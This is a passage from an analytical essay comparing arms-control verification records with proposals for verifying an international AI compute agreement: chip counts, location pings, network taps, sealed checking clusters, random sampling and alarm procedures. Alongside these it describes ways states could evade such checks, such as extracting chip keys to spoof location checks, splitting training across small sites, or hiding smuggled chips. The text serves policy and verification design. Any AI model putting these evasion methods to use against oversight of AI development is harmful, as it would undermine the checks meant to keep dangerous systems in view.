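Gan's monitoring cost of 27 per unit also leaves out the military and commercial secrets that inspectors might expose. The agreement cannot begin if that cost exceeds 47, so a government that valued the secrets at risk at more than 20 per unit would refuse the pause.

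## Have inspected treaties held better than uninspected ones?

Inspected treaties have probably held better than uninspected ones, but the record is a poor test because governments don't choose at random which treaties to inspect, and without inspectors a breach may never be discovered. Four arms control treaties with well-documented breaches show how much the means of checking mattered.

The Biological Weapons Convention bans the development, production and stockpiling of germ weapons, but it has never had inspectors. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. When the treaty took effect in 1975, the Soviet Union already had a nominally civilian organisation, Biopreparat, that hid much of its weapons work. The programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people.

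In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. When the United States asked about the outbreak in 1980, Soviet officials blamed tainted meat, and some American scientists found this plausible. Other countries got solid evidence of the wider programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of its institutes, defected to Britain. By then the Biological Weapons Convention had been in force for 14 years, and the Soviet Union had been breaching it on an industrial scale. Boris Yeltsin admitted to the programme in 1992. Russia then let American and British experts visit some civilian sites but never opened its military laboratories. In 2024 the State Department still judged that Russia had an offensive programme.

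The Chemical Weapons Convention has had inspectors since it took effect in 1997. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), and by July 2023 they had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

Inspections worked less well against undeclared weapons. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, under threat of American air strikes after a sarin attack near Damascus, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. Inspectors soon found signs that its declaration was incomplete. In April 2017 a sarin attack killed more than 80 people in the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun. The United States fired cruise missiles at a Syrian air base three days later, and within seven months a joint team from the OPCW and the United Nations held the Syrian government responsible. Russia then vetoed an extension of the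 team's mandate. The treaty's other members did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021.

Russia finished destroying its declared chemical weapons stockpile in September 2017, as the OPCW confirmed. Less than six months later, a nerve agent of a type developed in the Soviet Union poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian double agent, in the English city of Salisbury. The OPCW's laboratories identified the chemical within weeks. Britain blamed Russia, which denied responsibility, and Western governments expelled about 150 Russian diplomats.

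Any member of the convention may demand a "challenge inspection" of any site in another member's territory, but none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari write in *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* that states have historically not used this right when a great power backs the suspected state.

### A missile and a radar

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges from 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By June 1991 the two countries had destroyed 2,692 of them while inspectors from the other side watched. Andersson Sundén and colleagues describe how about thirty Americans also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for 13 years and checked what left the gate. The factory made a permitted missile that looked much like a banned one. Soviet inspectors did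 the same job at a plant in Utah.

Inspections ended in May 2001, as the treaty provided. American officials later said that Russia began testing a banned cruise missile, the 9M729, in 2008. By their account, Russia tested it to long range from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for some missiles, and then to short range from a mobile one. Neither test looked like a violation unless an analyst realised that both used the same missile. The United States raised the matter privately in 2013, publicly accused Russia in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. Russia denied the violation throughout.

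The end of inspections may not explain why the treaty failed, because more years of the same inspections might well have missed the 9M729. Inspectors had the right to visit only listed sites, and the factory they watched made ballistic missiles, while a different organisation developed the 9M729.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 had no on-site inspections, and each side relied on its own satellites to monitor the other. The treaty allowed new early-warning radars only on the edge of a country's territory, facing outward, so that neither side could use them to guide a nationwide missile defence. In 1983 an American satellite photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk in Siberia, about 700 kilometres from the nearest border. Washington formally declared it a violation in 1985. Moscow said the radar was for tracking objects in space, but in 1989 it admitted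 the violation and agreed to dismantle the radar, which never went into operation.

The satellite did better than inspectors might have done, since nobody can hide a building that size. A germ laboratory is easier to hide from a satellite because it looks like any other laboratory from above. The cases therefore differ mainly in whether the treaty's means of checking suited the thing it limited. Routine visits to declared sites played little part in exposing the breach in any of the four cases except Syria, where inspectors noticed gaps in the declaration.

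The chemical and biological weapons conventions make the fairest comparison, because they cover similar weapons and have nearly the same members, but only the chemical convention has routine inspections. No member of the chemical convention is known to have run a secret programme on the scale of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme. This is some evidence that inspections limit the size of a breach even when they can't prevent it. However, chemical arsenals are bulkier than biological ones and so harder to hide, and the Soviet Union no longer existed when the chemical convention took effect in 1997.

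### Counting treaties

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how they check compliance. In the strictest group, an independent body confirms what states report. In the next, states only report on themselves, and in the third, agreements only provide for consultation. The largest group, nearly 40% of the agreements, has no oversight.

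Governments concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s and none in the 2000s. Tefera and colleagues think such agreements require both sides to trust each other when they are very vulnerable. If so, inspected treaties may have held well because relations were good when states signed them, rather than because of the inspections.

Wan, Miars and colleagues, in *Trust but Quantify*, scored the verification provisions of 31 agreements from 0 to 100. The score combines six features:

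- the number of ways to check compliance;
- how deep inspectors' access goes;
- whether inspections start automatically or a party can delay or refuse them;
- how many stages of a weapon's life the checks cover;
- whether the inspectors are independent of the parties;
- whether the agreement provides for satellites and other national means of monitoring.

The number of checks and the depth of access count most toward the score. Treaties on high-risk weapons score about 14 points higher on average than those on low-risk ones, with many exceptions. The score measures a treaty's design, not whether its parties kept it, so the next table compares some of the scores with what happened.

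| Treaty | Verification score | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| START I (US and Soviet long-range nuclear arms) | 58.69 | Both sides made the cuts; expired in 2009 |
| INF Treaty | 53.74 | Missiles destroyed; later Russian breach; ended in 2019 |
| Open Skies (surveillance flights) | 36.47 | The US left in 2020 and Russia in 2021 |
| Biological Weapons Convention | 18.82 | Vast secret Soviet programme |
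| Antarctic Treaty (no military bases) | 17.35 | No known serious breach |
| Seabed Treaty (no nuclear weapons on the ocean floor) | 13.82 | No known breach |

Treaties with high scores have not consistently held better than those with low ones. This is partly because the score is crude. The Antarctic Treaty ranks near the bottom, although it lets its main parties inspect any station at any time. A better explanation is that some treaties hardly need inspectors. The Seabed Treaty, for example, bans nuclear weapons from the ocean floor, where few governments wanted to put them because they would have been hard to maintain and protect.

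Who inspects a treaty varies with the number of parties. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification provisions in 33 treaties and found that in treaties between two states, the parties carried out inspections themselves 95% of the time. In treaties with many members, an international institution did so in about 47% of cases. They argue that a neutral body's findings are harder to dismiss as political. Russia and Syria still dismissed the OPCW's findings, but the other members had an agreed set of facts to act on.

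Inspections also distort counts of known breaches, because they deter some breaches and reveal others. Suppose, using invented figures, that states would break an uninspected treaty ten times and outsiders would discover two of the breaches. If inspectors deterred five of the ten and discovered four of the rest, the inspected treaty would have twice as many known breaches, although states broke it half as often. Without Pasechnik and the accident at Sverdlovsk, the Biological Weapons Convention might have looked like a treaty that held without inspections.

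### Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty stop anyone?

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) has enough members for a statistical comparison. Nearly every state has joined, and all but five of the members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons and to accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, points out in *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?* that no country has produced nuclear weapons while subject to the treaty and its inspections. Some members tried, including Iraq, which ran a secret weapons programme alongside its inspected sites. North Korea is the only member to have withdrawn.

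Of 13 statistical studies, six found less proliferation among NPT members, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship, according to CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*. The obvious objection is that governments choose whether to join, and a government with no interest in nuclear weapons gives up nothing by promising not to build them.

Comparing a treaty's members with outsiders can be misleading, as a made-up example shows. Suppose 20 of 100 states are interested in the bomb, and each of those has a 10% chance of pursuing it in any year, whether or not it has joined the treaty. The other 80 never pursue it. If 70 of the uninterested states join but only 5 of the interested ones do, the average yearly chance of pursuit is 0.7% for members and 6% for outsiders. Outsiders are nine times as likely to pursue the bomb, although the treaty has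 changed nobody's behaviour.

Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty in each year, given its circumstances. They then paired members with non-members that were similar on this and other measures, so that the comparison should depend less on which countries had chosen to join. In the matched sample, non-members had a 6.65% chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14% for members.

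CSIS considers this the most credible statistical answer so far but doubts that statistics can ever settle the question. Matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe, and a government that wants the bomb has good reason to hide that intention. Fuhrmann and Lupu calculated that hidden differences would have to be quite large to reverse their result. Even if they are right, the result does not isolate the effect of inspections, because treaty members also get access to civilian nuclear technology and risk sanctions if they cheat.

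### Do states sign only what they would do anyway?

International lawyers and political scientists argued about the same problem in the 1990s. In *On Compliance*, Chayes and Chayes (1993) assumed that states tend to keep their treaties. They thought no one could prove either this or the opposing view that states break treaties whenever it suits them. They asked, for example, how to count Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait.

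Chayes and Chayes gave three reasons for assuming that states usually comply with treaties. Officials have little time to reassess every commitment, so they follow the existing rule. States negotiate treaties to suit their own interests, which they sometimes discover while negotiating. And officials feel some obligation to obey the law, which is why governments argue so hard over wording before they sign. Chayes and Chayes thought that when states fall short, the cause is usually vague language, a lack of money or skill, or the time it takes to change an economy, and rarely a decision to cheat. They therefore favoured more openness, help and discussion, and seldom punishment.

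Chayes and Chayes wrote that all American charges of Soviet arms control violations were open to dispute, except the one about the Krasnoyarsk radar. Their account of good Soviet behaviour left out the largest breach, the germ-weapons programme, which violated the treaty that had no inspectors. Yeltsin had admitted to the programme the year before they wrote.

In the best-known answer, *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue that governments that can't enforce a demanding treaty may sign an easy one and then comply with it. They imagine a school board member who counts the wrong notes at concerts in two districts, one of which has cut rehearsals by 75%. Both orchestras make few mistakes, so she decides that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestra with fewer rehearsals may have chosen easier music.

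Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. The earlier smooth-risk illustration can show why depth matters. When L is 2, two racing states each go to a capability of 0.75. The next table compares three possible ceilings on capability. Its last column uses (T − C)/(T − R) to calculate the chance of detection that makes cheating no better than complying.

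| Ceiling | Each state's gain over racing if both comply | Extra gain from cheating alone | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.0225 | 0.0025 | 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.0525 | 0.0225 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0625 | 50% |

A researcher who had seen only treaties like the one in the top row would find good compliance with hardly any inspection, and might wrongly expect the same with a ceiling of 0.5. The table also suggests a ceiling of 0.6 as a compromise, because lowering it to 0.5 adds only 0.01 to each state's gain from the treaty but nearly triples the temptation to cheat.

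The record of nuclear arms control partly fits this argument. Downs and colleagues note that SALT II let the number of land-based missiles with multiple warheads grow by 40% between its signing in 1979 and 1985. Its limits closely matched what both sides had planned to build. The INF Treaty and START I cut much deeper, but the Soviet system was changing and then collapsing, so nobody knows how many missiles Moscow would have kept without the treaties.

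The naval treaty signed in Washington in 1922 was deep for its time, and its parties broke it often. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, exceeded its announced size by a fifth. Two American aircraft carriers came to about 36,000 tons although the limit for such ships was 33,000. (Washington claimed that another clause allowed the extra 3,000 tons, which is the sort of ambiguity Chayes and Chayes had in mind.)

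Downs and colleagues show that states' high rate of compliance with the treaties they have chosen to sign is weak evidence that they would comply with one as demanding as a ceiling on frontier AI, which would stop governments from doing something they badly want to do. They do not show that states would break every deep treaty, and they concede that some have lasted without much enforcement.

### Screening and constraining

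Economic treaties offer more data than arms control treaties. Article VIII of the International Monetary Fund's founding agreement commits a state not to restrict payments for foreign trade and other current transactions. States accept this obligation at different times, so researchers can compare their behaviour before and after they accept it.

von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, used yearly data on up to 133 countries from 1967 to 1997. Countries that had accepted the obligation restricted payments in 26% of the yearly observations, against 76% for the others. But the change came early. About four years before signing, the share of future signatories with restrictions fell from 70% to 31%, and after allowing for other influences, von Stein could not distinguish their behaviour in those years from that of countries that had already signed. The IMF encouraged countries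 to sign once they had removed their restrictions, so the commitment seemed mostly to screen for countries that were ready to comply. A statistical correction for unobserved differences, such as a government's political will, led her to conclude that the obligation itself did little to constrain them.

Simmons and Hopkins (2005) replied in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* that a treaty can both screen governments and constrain them. If breaking a commitment has serious consequences, only governments that expect to keep it will sign, and the same consequences will deter them from breaking it when circumstances change. Some governments may also have removed their restrictions early because they intended to sign, so the treaty would have affected them before they joined.

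They also disputed the statistics. Simmons's original study had estimated that signing made a country up to 27 percentage points less likely to impose restrictions. By their reading, von Stein's comparable figure was 13 points, but most of the drop came from changes to the model other than her correction for selection, particularly in how it handled the time since a country's last restriction. When they removed the correction, the estimated effect one year after a country's last restriction rose only from 13 points to 16. Their own comparison of matched countries gave results close to the original 27.

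Simmons and Hopkins make the more convincing case, that a treaty can screen states and also constrain them. Estimates of how much it constrains them depend on the method, and neither side's figure transfers easily to weapons. Banks and traders can see when a state restricts payments, so verification under Article VIII is nearly perfect.

Screening has some value for arms control too. If a government that planned to cheat would refuse intrusive inspections, other governments could learn something from its refusal before they gave anything up. This works less well when a government has innocent reasons to refuse, such as protecting military secrets, or when a new leader inherits a promise that an earlier one meant to keep.

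### Finding a breach and doing nothing

Some critics think the debate over inspections misses the main weakness of treaties, which is that democracies often find out about breaches and then fail to act. Dodge (2026) makes this argument in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, published by the National Institute for Public Policy, an American think tank that favours stronger nuclear forces. She writes that leaders who have promoted a treaty don't want to tell voters it has failed, and that a public accusation may oblige them to spend more on defence.

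Her strongest example is Germany after the First World War. For several years the Allies could inspect almost anywhere in the country, which no later inspectors could do in the Soviet Union. The Allies found violations but did little about them. The British disarmament campaigner Philip Noel-Baker wrote that after 1925 the system failed because "there was no general will to enforce it". Later, Britain accepted Germany's word that the battleship *Bismarck* displaced 35,000 tons. It actually displaced 41,700, and the Admiralty at first rejected its own intelligence service's estimates.

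Dodge finds the same slowness in the INF case. The United States spent at least a year asking Russia for an explanation before accusing it publicly, then took another two years to call a meeting of the treaty's dispute commission. Russia expanded the forbidden activity in the meantime.

In Gan's model of a pause, a 32% chance of detection was just enough to deter cheating, but that figure assumes that the victim always responds. If the victim responded to only half of the breaches it detected, the chance of detection would have to double to 64%. If it responded to fewer than about a third, even certain detection would not be enough.

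Chayes and Chayes argue that a treaty needs only an acceptable level of compliance. Ignoring a small breach may be wiser than losing an agreement that still limits thousands of weapons. They also point out that the United States itself tested the limits of the first SALT agreement, which prohibited deliberate concealment from satellites, by putting opaque shelters over missile silos during construction work in the 1970s.

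Dodge argues that Moscow gave up the Krasnoyarsk radar because Soviet politics had changed, and that American pressure had little to do with it. But in 1988 Washington had said it would conclude no new strategic arms treaty while the radar stood, and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted such a treaty. Both explanations may be partly right, since an earlier Soviet leader might have cared less about the treaty. In either case, satellite detection let Washington press its complaint for six years before the radar was finished.

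Dodge's cases are also mostly failures, so they can't show how often democracies let breaches pass. They do show that responding to a detected breach can take as long as detecting it. The formal finding of a violation came two years after the first photograph of the radar, and the United States decided to leave the INF Treaty about five years after the first private complaint about the 9M729. In Gan's example, the time available to respond is 12 months at the start of the pause and then shrinks.

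Dodge wants Congress to demand a list of the most likely violations, and what the government would do about each, before it approves a treaty. She accepts that the list could not bind a later Congress or president. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want unusual patterns of computer use to trigger an AI inspection automatically, so that no government has to make an accusation first. That could prevent a delay like the months the US government spent deciding whether to complain about the 9M729, but it would not shorten the years the government then spent deciding what to do.

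## What can inspectors check about AI without exposing secrets?

Inspectors could already count the chips in a declared data centre without learning much else. To find out what the chips are doing, they would need either access to an AI company's most valuable secrets or equipment that engineers are still developing.

Rivals have faced this trade-off between transparency and security with many other weapons. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that it is the main obstacle to limiting arms. If secret cheating were the only worry, a state could prove its compliance by letting the other side look. But inspectors searching a base for banned weapons also learn how to attack it. They need enough access to deter cheating, but not so much that their own government would gain more by exploiting what they saw than by keeping the agreement.

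In the first prisoner's dilemma, where T is 5, C is 3 and R is 1, cheating is no longer worthwhile once the chance of detection reaches 50%. Suppose access gives a detection chance of q, and the inspecting state could get 1 + 3q by breaking the agreement and using what it had learned. That is less than the 3 it gets by complying as long as q is below 67%, so any level of access that puts q between 50% and 67% works. If the secrets are more valuable and exploiting them brings 1 + 5q, the upper limit falls to 40%, which is below the 50% needed to deter cheating. No level of access then suits both governments, although both would be better off with the agreement.

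In Coe and Vaynman's model, a deal is always possible if inspections reveal only whether a state is complying, however tempting it is to cheat. With perfect monitoring, a state that cheated would do no better than if it had armed without an agreement, and both sides save money by complying. The model assumes that inspectors cost almost nothing and never raise false alarms, and neither assumption is safe for AI.

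### Why inspections could not clear Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations required Iraq to give up its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and sent inspectors to check. For years Iraq hid parts of its nuclear programme and most of its biological one, which came to light only when Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected after a family quarrel. By 1996 Iraq had suspended its programmes, though it planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

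To prove this, Iraq would have had to let inspectors into the places Saddam's survival depended on. He lived in palaces large enough to hide weapons work, so inspectors searching them would have seen how his guards protected him. Inspectors also needed to question the Special Security Office, which had hidden the weapons programmes and also ran his personal security. The United States was trying to have him overthrown, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup.

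Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, report that almost all the inspections Iraq obstructed involved such sites. In captured recordings, Saddam and his officials discuss whether agreeing to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime. Some American analysts suspected this motive, but senior officials took the refusals as evidence that Iraq was hiding weapons. In 2002 the intelligence agencies concluded, almost entirely on presumption, that the programmes were continuing. The lack of evidence did not reassure the agencies because Iraq was known to be good at concealment.

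Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the trade-off, Iraq would have accepted full inspections and there would have been no war in 2003. They make a good case that fear for the regime explains Iraq's refusals, but it is more doubtful that full inspections would have prevented the war. In late 2002, under threat of invasion, Iraq let inspectors back in, even into a palace. The inspectors had found no active weapons programme by the time the United States invaded. The US government may by then have wanted Saddam gone whatever they found.

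### Making an inspection reveal less

Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships but not armies or air forces. Spies and newspapers could follow a battleship's construction, which took years in an open dockyard. Aircraft factories could switch quickly from civil to military work, so a limit on air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain's Admiralty opposed inspections partly because they might show other countries that some of its stocks had fallen to "a dangerously low level".

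In the early 1980s, the United States proposed letting inspectors visit any Soviet missile site at any time. Moscow refused, and American officials eventually realised that they could not accept Soviet inspectors on those terms either. The INF Treaty of 1987 relied on more limited inspections. At the missile factory, a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the gate was a banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a similar instrument that told two Soviet missiles apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off.

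These cases fit the theory well, but Coe and Vaynman chose them, and it is hard to judge how severe a trade-off was without being influenced by whether the talks succeeded. Governments may also complain about spying when they really object to the limit itself. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) avoid picking cases by examining 24 technologies meant to cover all the main kinds of modern weapon. For each technology, they ask how easily outsiders can tell military from civilian uses, which affects how much inspectors need to see. They also ask how widely armed forces and the economy use it, which affects how much else inspectors would see.

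| | Few uses | Many uses |
|---|---|---|
| **Military use easy to recognise** | Long-range ballistic missiles: few obstacles to checking | Warships and aircraft: intelligence or limited access can be enough |
| **Military use hard to recognise** | Nuclear technology: states have accepted intensive inspections | Drones, cyber weapons and space weapons: almost no agreements |

Vaynman and Volpe call the bottom right-hand corner the "dead zone". Much of AI seems to belong there, because the same model can help a bank find flaws in its software or a spy exploit them. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) considers some AI agreements verifiable but expects severe political obstacles to detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons.

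A ceiling on frontier AI may be easier to check than a ban on military AI. Inspectors would have to tell permitted training from forbidden training, but not military projects from civilian ones, since a superintelligence could be dangerous whoever ordered it. Frontier training takes thousands of specialised chips, so checking it would be more like checking uranium enrichment than checking drones. But a data centre that trains frontier models may also hold customers' data and do work for the armed forces, so inspectors would be close to many secrets unrelated to the treaty.

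### What can be counted

The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief by its scientific advisers, says that the things outsiders can verify now or soon include how much compute exists, roughly where it is, and how its owners divide it between training models and running them. Baker and colleagues explain that chips are the best thing to count because electricity has many other uses and algorithms take up so little physical space that they are easy to hide.

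*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests that inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to make sure none leave. Later, the chips could report their own locations. Servers in known places would time how long a chip took to answer a message. Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so if the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the chip would be no more than 1,000 kilometres away. This check would expose only the chip's general location, but a state could defeat the check by extracting the chip's secret key and making another device answer in its place.

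Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centres, because few companies can make advanced chips and a forbidden training run could be spread over many sites. For example, a state might split a run that needed 100,000 chips across 20 sites with 5,000 each, so inspectors might have to monitor fairly small data centres too. Baker and colleagues limit their proposals to activities that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, which could leave small clusters unchecked.

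The count also doesn't show what the chips are used for. A power meter can show that they are busy, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that it could reliably distinguish training from other work if a state tried to disguise it. They suggest making some chips unsuitable for large training runs instead. Groups of 128 chips could have fast internal connections but very slow ones to the outside. The chips could still send text to a chatbot's users but could not exchange data fast enough to take part efficiently in a large training run. Inspectors would need to check the cables but would not see the code.

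### Six layers of verification

A treaty that allowed some advanced training would need closer checks. Baker and colleagues divide these into four tasks:

- confirming that declared work took place as described;
- testing whether that work obeyed the rules;
- making sure that known data centres did no large undeclared work;
- making sure that there are no large hidden clusters.

They propose six layers of verification, each intended to cover all four tasks.

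| Layer | What it could detect | What it could expose | Readiness in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | False or missing declarations, by comparing them with signed records of the chips' work | Models, data and code, if the security fails | Current features probably breakable; chips may need replacing |
| Network taps, which sample the data passing between chips | Traffic that declared work does not explain | The sampled data, if a tap leaks | Needs development, but some versions could be added to existing chips |
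| Analogue sensors, which measure power use, heat and similar signals | More computing than was declared | Physical traces of the work; checking it also requires code and data | Unsolved technical problems |
| Whistleblower programmes | Any breach that staff know about | Whatever an informant passes on | Could start soon |
| Interviews with staff | Breaches, through admissions or inconsistent accounts | Trade secrets, if questions go too far | Could start soon |
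| National intelligence | Any kind of breach | Whatever spies find | Already in use |

A government that wanted to cheat would choose the violation inspectors were least likely to detect. If they had a 95% chance of catching a false declaration but only a 20% chance of finding a hidden cluster, it would build a hidden cluster. Extra layers of verification would help. Three independent layers, each with a 30% chance of finding the cluster, would together have a 66% chance. In practice the layers might not be independent, because a government able to frighten its engineers into silence would weaken both the whistleblower programme and the interviews.

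The chips' own security features would give the most precise information, but their security record is poor. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high official rating. Replacing 4 million of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips with more secure ones could cost $120 billion. Baker and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that both countries could examine before use.

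Those devices would still have to check confidential work without revealing it. One possibility is a small computing centre with two rings of security. The inspecting state would supply and run the computers, so it could trust the result. The inspected state would control the surrounding room and let out only a short agreed answer, such as pass or fail. The computers would rerun randomly chosen parts of a declared training run and compare the results with those the company had reported.

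Even with perfect equipment, inspectors could not be sure whether an AI system was dangerous. They could confirm that a model had used less compute than the limit, but it might still be able to do what the treaty was meant to prevent. Fujimoto and Benz, who work at an American national laboratory, point out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, and see no comparable way to detect harmful behaviour in an AI system before it happens.

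### Opening the laboratories

Scher and Thiergart note that more access can often make up for missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* takes this idea furthest, proposing that American and Chinese inspectors get broad physical access to each other's leading AI companies. The inspectors could read, but not change, the companies' messages, work logs and code. The companies' existing monitoring systems would provide much of the information. They could probably enforce detailed rules, including a ban on AI systems doing AI research by themselves, without waiting for new equipment.

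Inspecting whole laboratories would expose very valuable secrets. Chinese inspectors who read an American company's code would learn how to train better models, and so would American inspectors in China. The country that was behind would usually learn more. If it also had a secret project, what its inspectors learned could speed that project up, so inspections meant to prevent a breach could make it more dangerous. Whole-laboratory inspection would therefore suit governments that were very frightened of AI or had little left to hide from each other.

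### What engineers are building in 2026

*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, Cankaya's working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes a way to check existing data centres while keeping the data on site. Network taps record the traffic between chips and give the inspecting state only a hash, a short fingerprint that does not reveal the original data. The inspected company stores the data. Inspectors later pick random pieces, which the company must enter into a sealed computer system. That system checks each piece against its hash to detect any alteration, repeats the work and gives only an agreed answer.

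Random checks work well when a cheater has to avoid detection every time. If inspectors check one piece of work in a thousand at random, they have a 63% chance of catching at least one of 1,000 forbidden pieces, and more than a 99% chance if there are 5,000.

Cankaya's design goals are for the equipment to cost less than 10%, and ideally less than 1%, as much as the hardware it monitors, and to take weeks or months to install. Cankaya invites engineers and security specialists to find mistakes in the paper. Cankaya also assumes guards, cameras and occasional physical inspections, because a state could practise attacks in secret on a copy of the system.

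Others have begun building parts of such a system. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's pilot, which will combine network taps with repeated calculations on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The firm is also working on ways to hash network traffic, analyse power use and wipe chips' memory. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports that participants in a two-day workshop in Berkeley mostly agreed on a minimum version, which would use devices added to existing data centres and a checking cluster that can send out very little information.

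*Introducing Plan A* (2026), an essay by a writer who contributed to the scenario, estimates that the technology to monitor whole data centres would take one or two years to get ready. That may be optimistic. A pilot on one rack can show that the method works, but not that it would withstand a government trying to defeat it across hundreds of thousands of chips. Friedman notes that, by Plan A's own assessment, many essential systems do not exist yet. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore probably have to begin with chip counts, interviews and intelligence.

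### How much could a hidden project do?

The AI Futures Project estimates in *Introducing Plan A* that investigators could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and sales records would lead to many of the others. Inspectors at the chip factories would then make sure new chips went only to monitored sites.

Comments on *Additional research for Plan A* quote an estimate, with 80% confidence, that a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute before the United States had unambiguous evidence. The missing 1.5% is close to the top of that range. The median estimate is equivalent to 1.5 million H100s. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents at the start of 2029, and roughly half are used for AI research. At the median, the hidden project would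 therefore have less than a sixtieth of the compute used for AI research elsewhere. *Introducing Plan A* reports that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion.

That result is reassuring, but it depends on uncertain figures. The post on further research says team members had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain. Smuggling also shows how incomplete sales records can be. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The median estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's total compute. Indictments and press investigations account for fewer than half of those.

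The Chinese government may know about smuggled chips and could declare them under a treaty. Even 660,000 such chips would provide about 0.3% of the compute in the 2029 scenario. But if Beijing left some out, American sales records might not reveal them, and investigators would then have to find them by other means.

More efficient algorithms would make chips hidden from inspectors more dangerous, and could make even an accurate chip count useless. Suppose, with invented figures, that building a dangerous system in one year takes 96 million chips and a secret project has 1.5 million. If better algorithms halve the number needed every year, the secret project has enough after six years. If each halving takes two years, it has enough after twelve.

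Plan A is meant to delay the point at which scattered academic-grade computers can train a dangerous system. It restricts new algorithms, which could leak to a secret project, but allows compute to grow under inspection. *Introducing Plan A* accepts that a trustworthy deal becomes impossible after that point, and proposes that the parties finish what they need to do before then. Baker and colleagues also doubt that any limit on compute can hold indefinitely. They suggest using the time to prepare defences, and slowing chip production if the preparation takes too long.

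### Deciding what an alarm means

A system that checks millions of pieces of work every day will produce innocent mismatches. If it checked 3 million a day and one in a million failed because of a hardware fault, there would be three false alarms a day, or more than a thousand a year. Inspectors who dismissed them all as faults could miss real cheating, but the treaty would soon collapse if they treated each one as a violation. Cankaya cites Iraq as a warning against escalating on ambiguous evidence and wants extensive testing beforehand, so that inspectors know what ordinary errors look like.

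The parties could also agree in advance on what happens after an alarm. Baker and colleagues suggest starting with a request for clarification and a focused investigation. If doubts remained, the inspecting state could demand closer inspection, then a temporary shutdown of the suspect chips, and finally partial penalties. But closer inspection again risks exposing secrets, and a government that refused it to protect other secrets might look guilty, as Iraq did.

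Friedman objects to the word "trustless", which Plan A's supporters use to describe such a system. The parties would still have to trust the first declarations of compute, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settled disputes. They would also have to trust each other not to use inspections to spy.

Officials judging the evidence might ignore it for the political reasons that Dodge describes, or because an accusation could halt a project that was making their country rich. Plan A describes such failures in its scenario, in which monitoring works but regulators defer to the companies they oversee or approve systems whose dangers they underestimate. A fixed procedure could force officials to ask for an explanation of a suspicious result, but they could still accept a poor one.

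## Do states keep promises for the sake of honour or reputation?

A government that expects inspectors would miss a secret AI project may still keep its promise not to run one. It may want to protect its reputation in case a breach comes out some other way, or its national honour, which it would lose by breaking the promise even if nobody found out. Politicians use the same words for both motives, so evidence offered for one often turns out to concern the other.

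The idea that honour binds rulers to their treaties is very old. Rulers used to swear to treaties before their gods. The Romans admired Regulus, a general whom Carthage captured and later sent to Rome to negotiate after he swore to return. According to the story, which historians doubt, he advised the Senate to reject Carthage's terms, then kept his oath and died under torture. Today, the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (1969) obliges states to perform their treaties in good faith. If one state commits a serious breach, the convention lets the others suspend or end the treaty.

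### When honour was a reason not to agree

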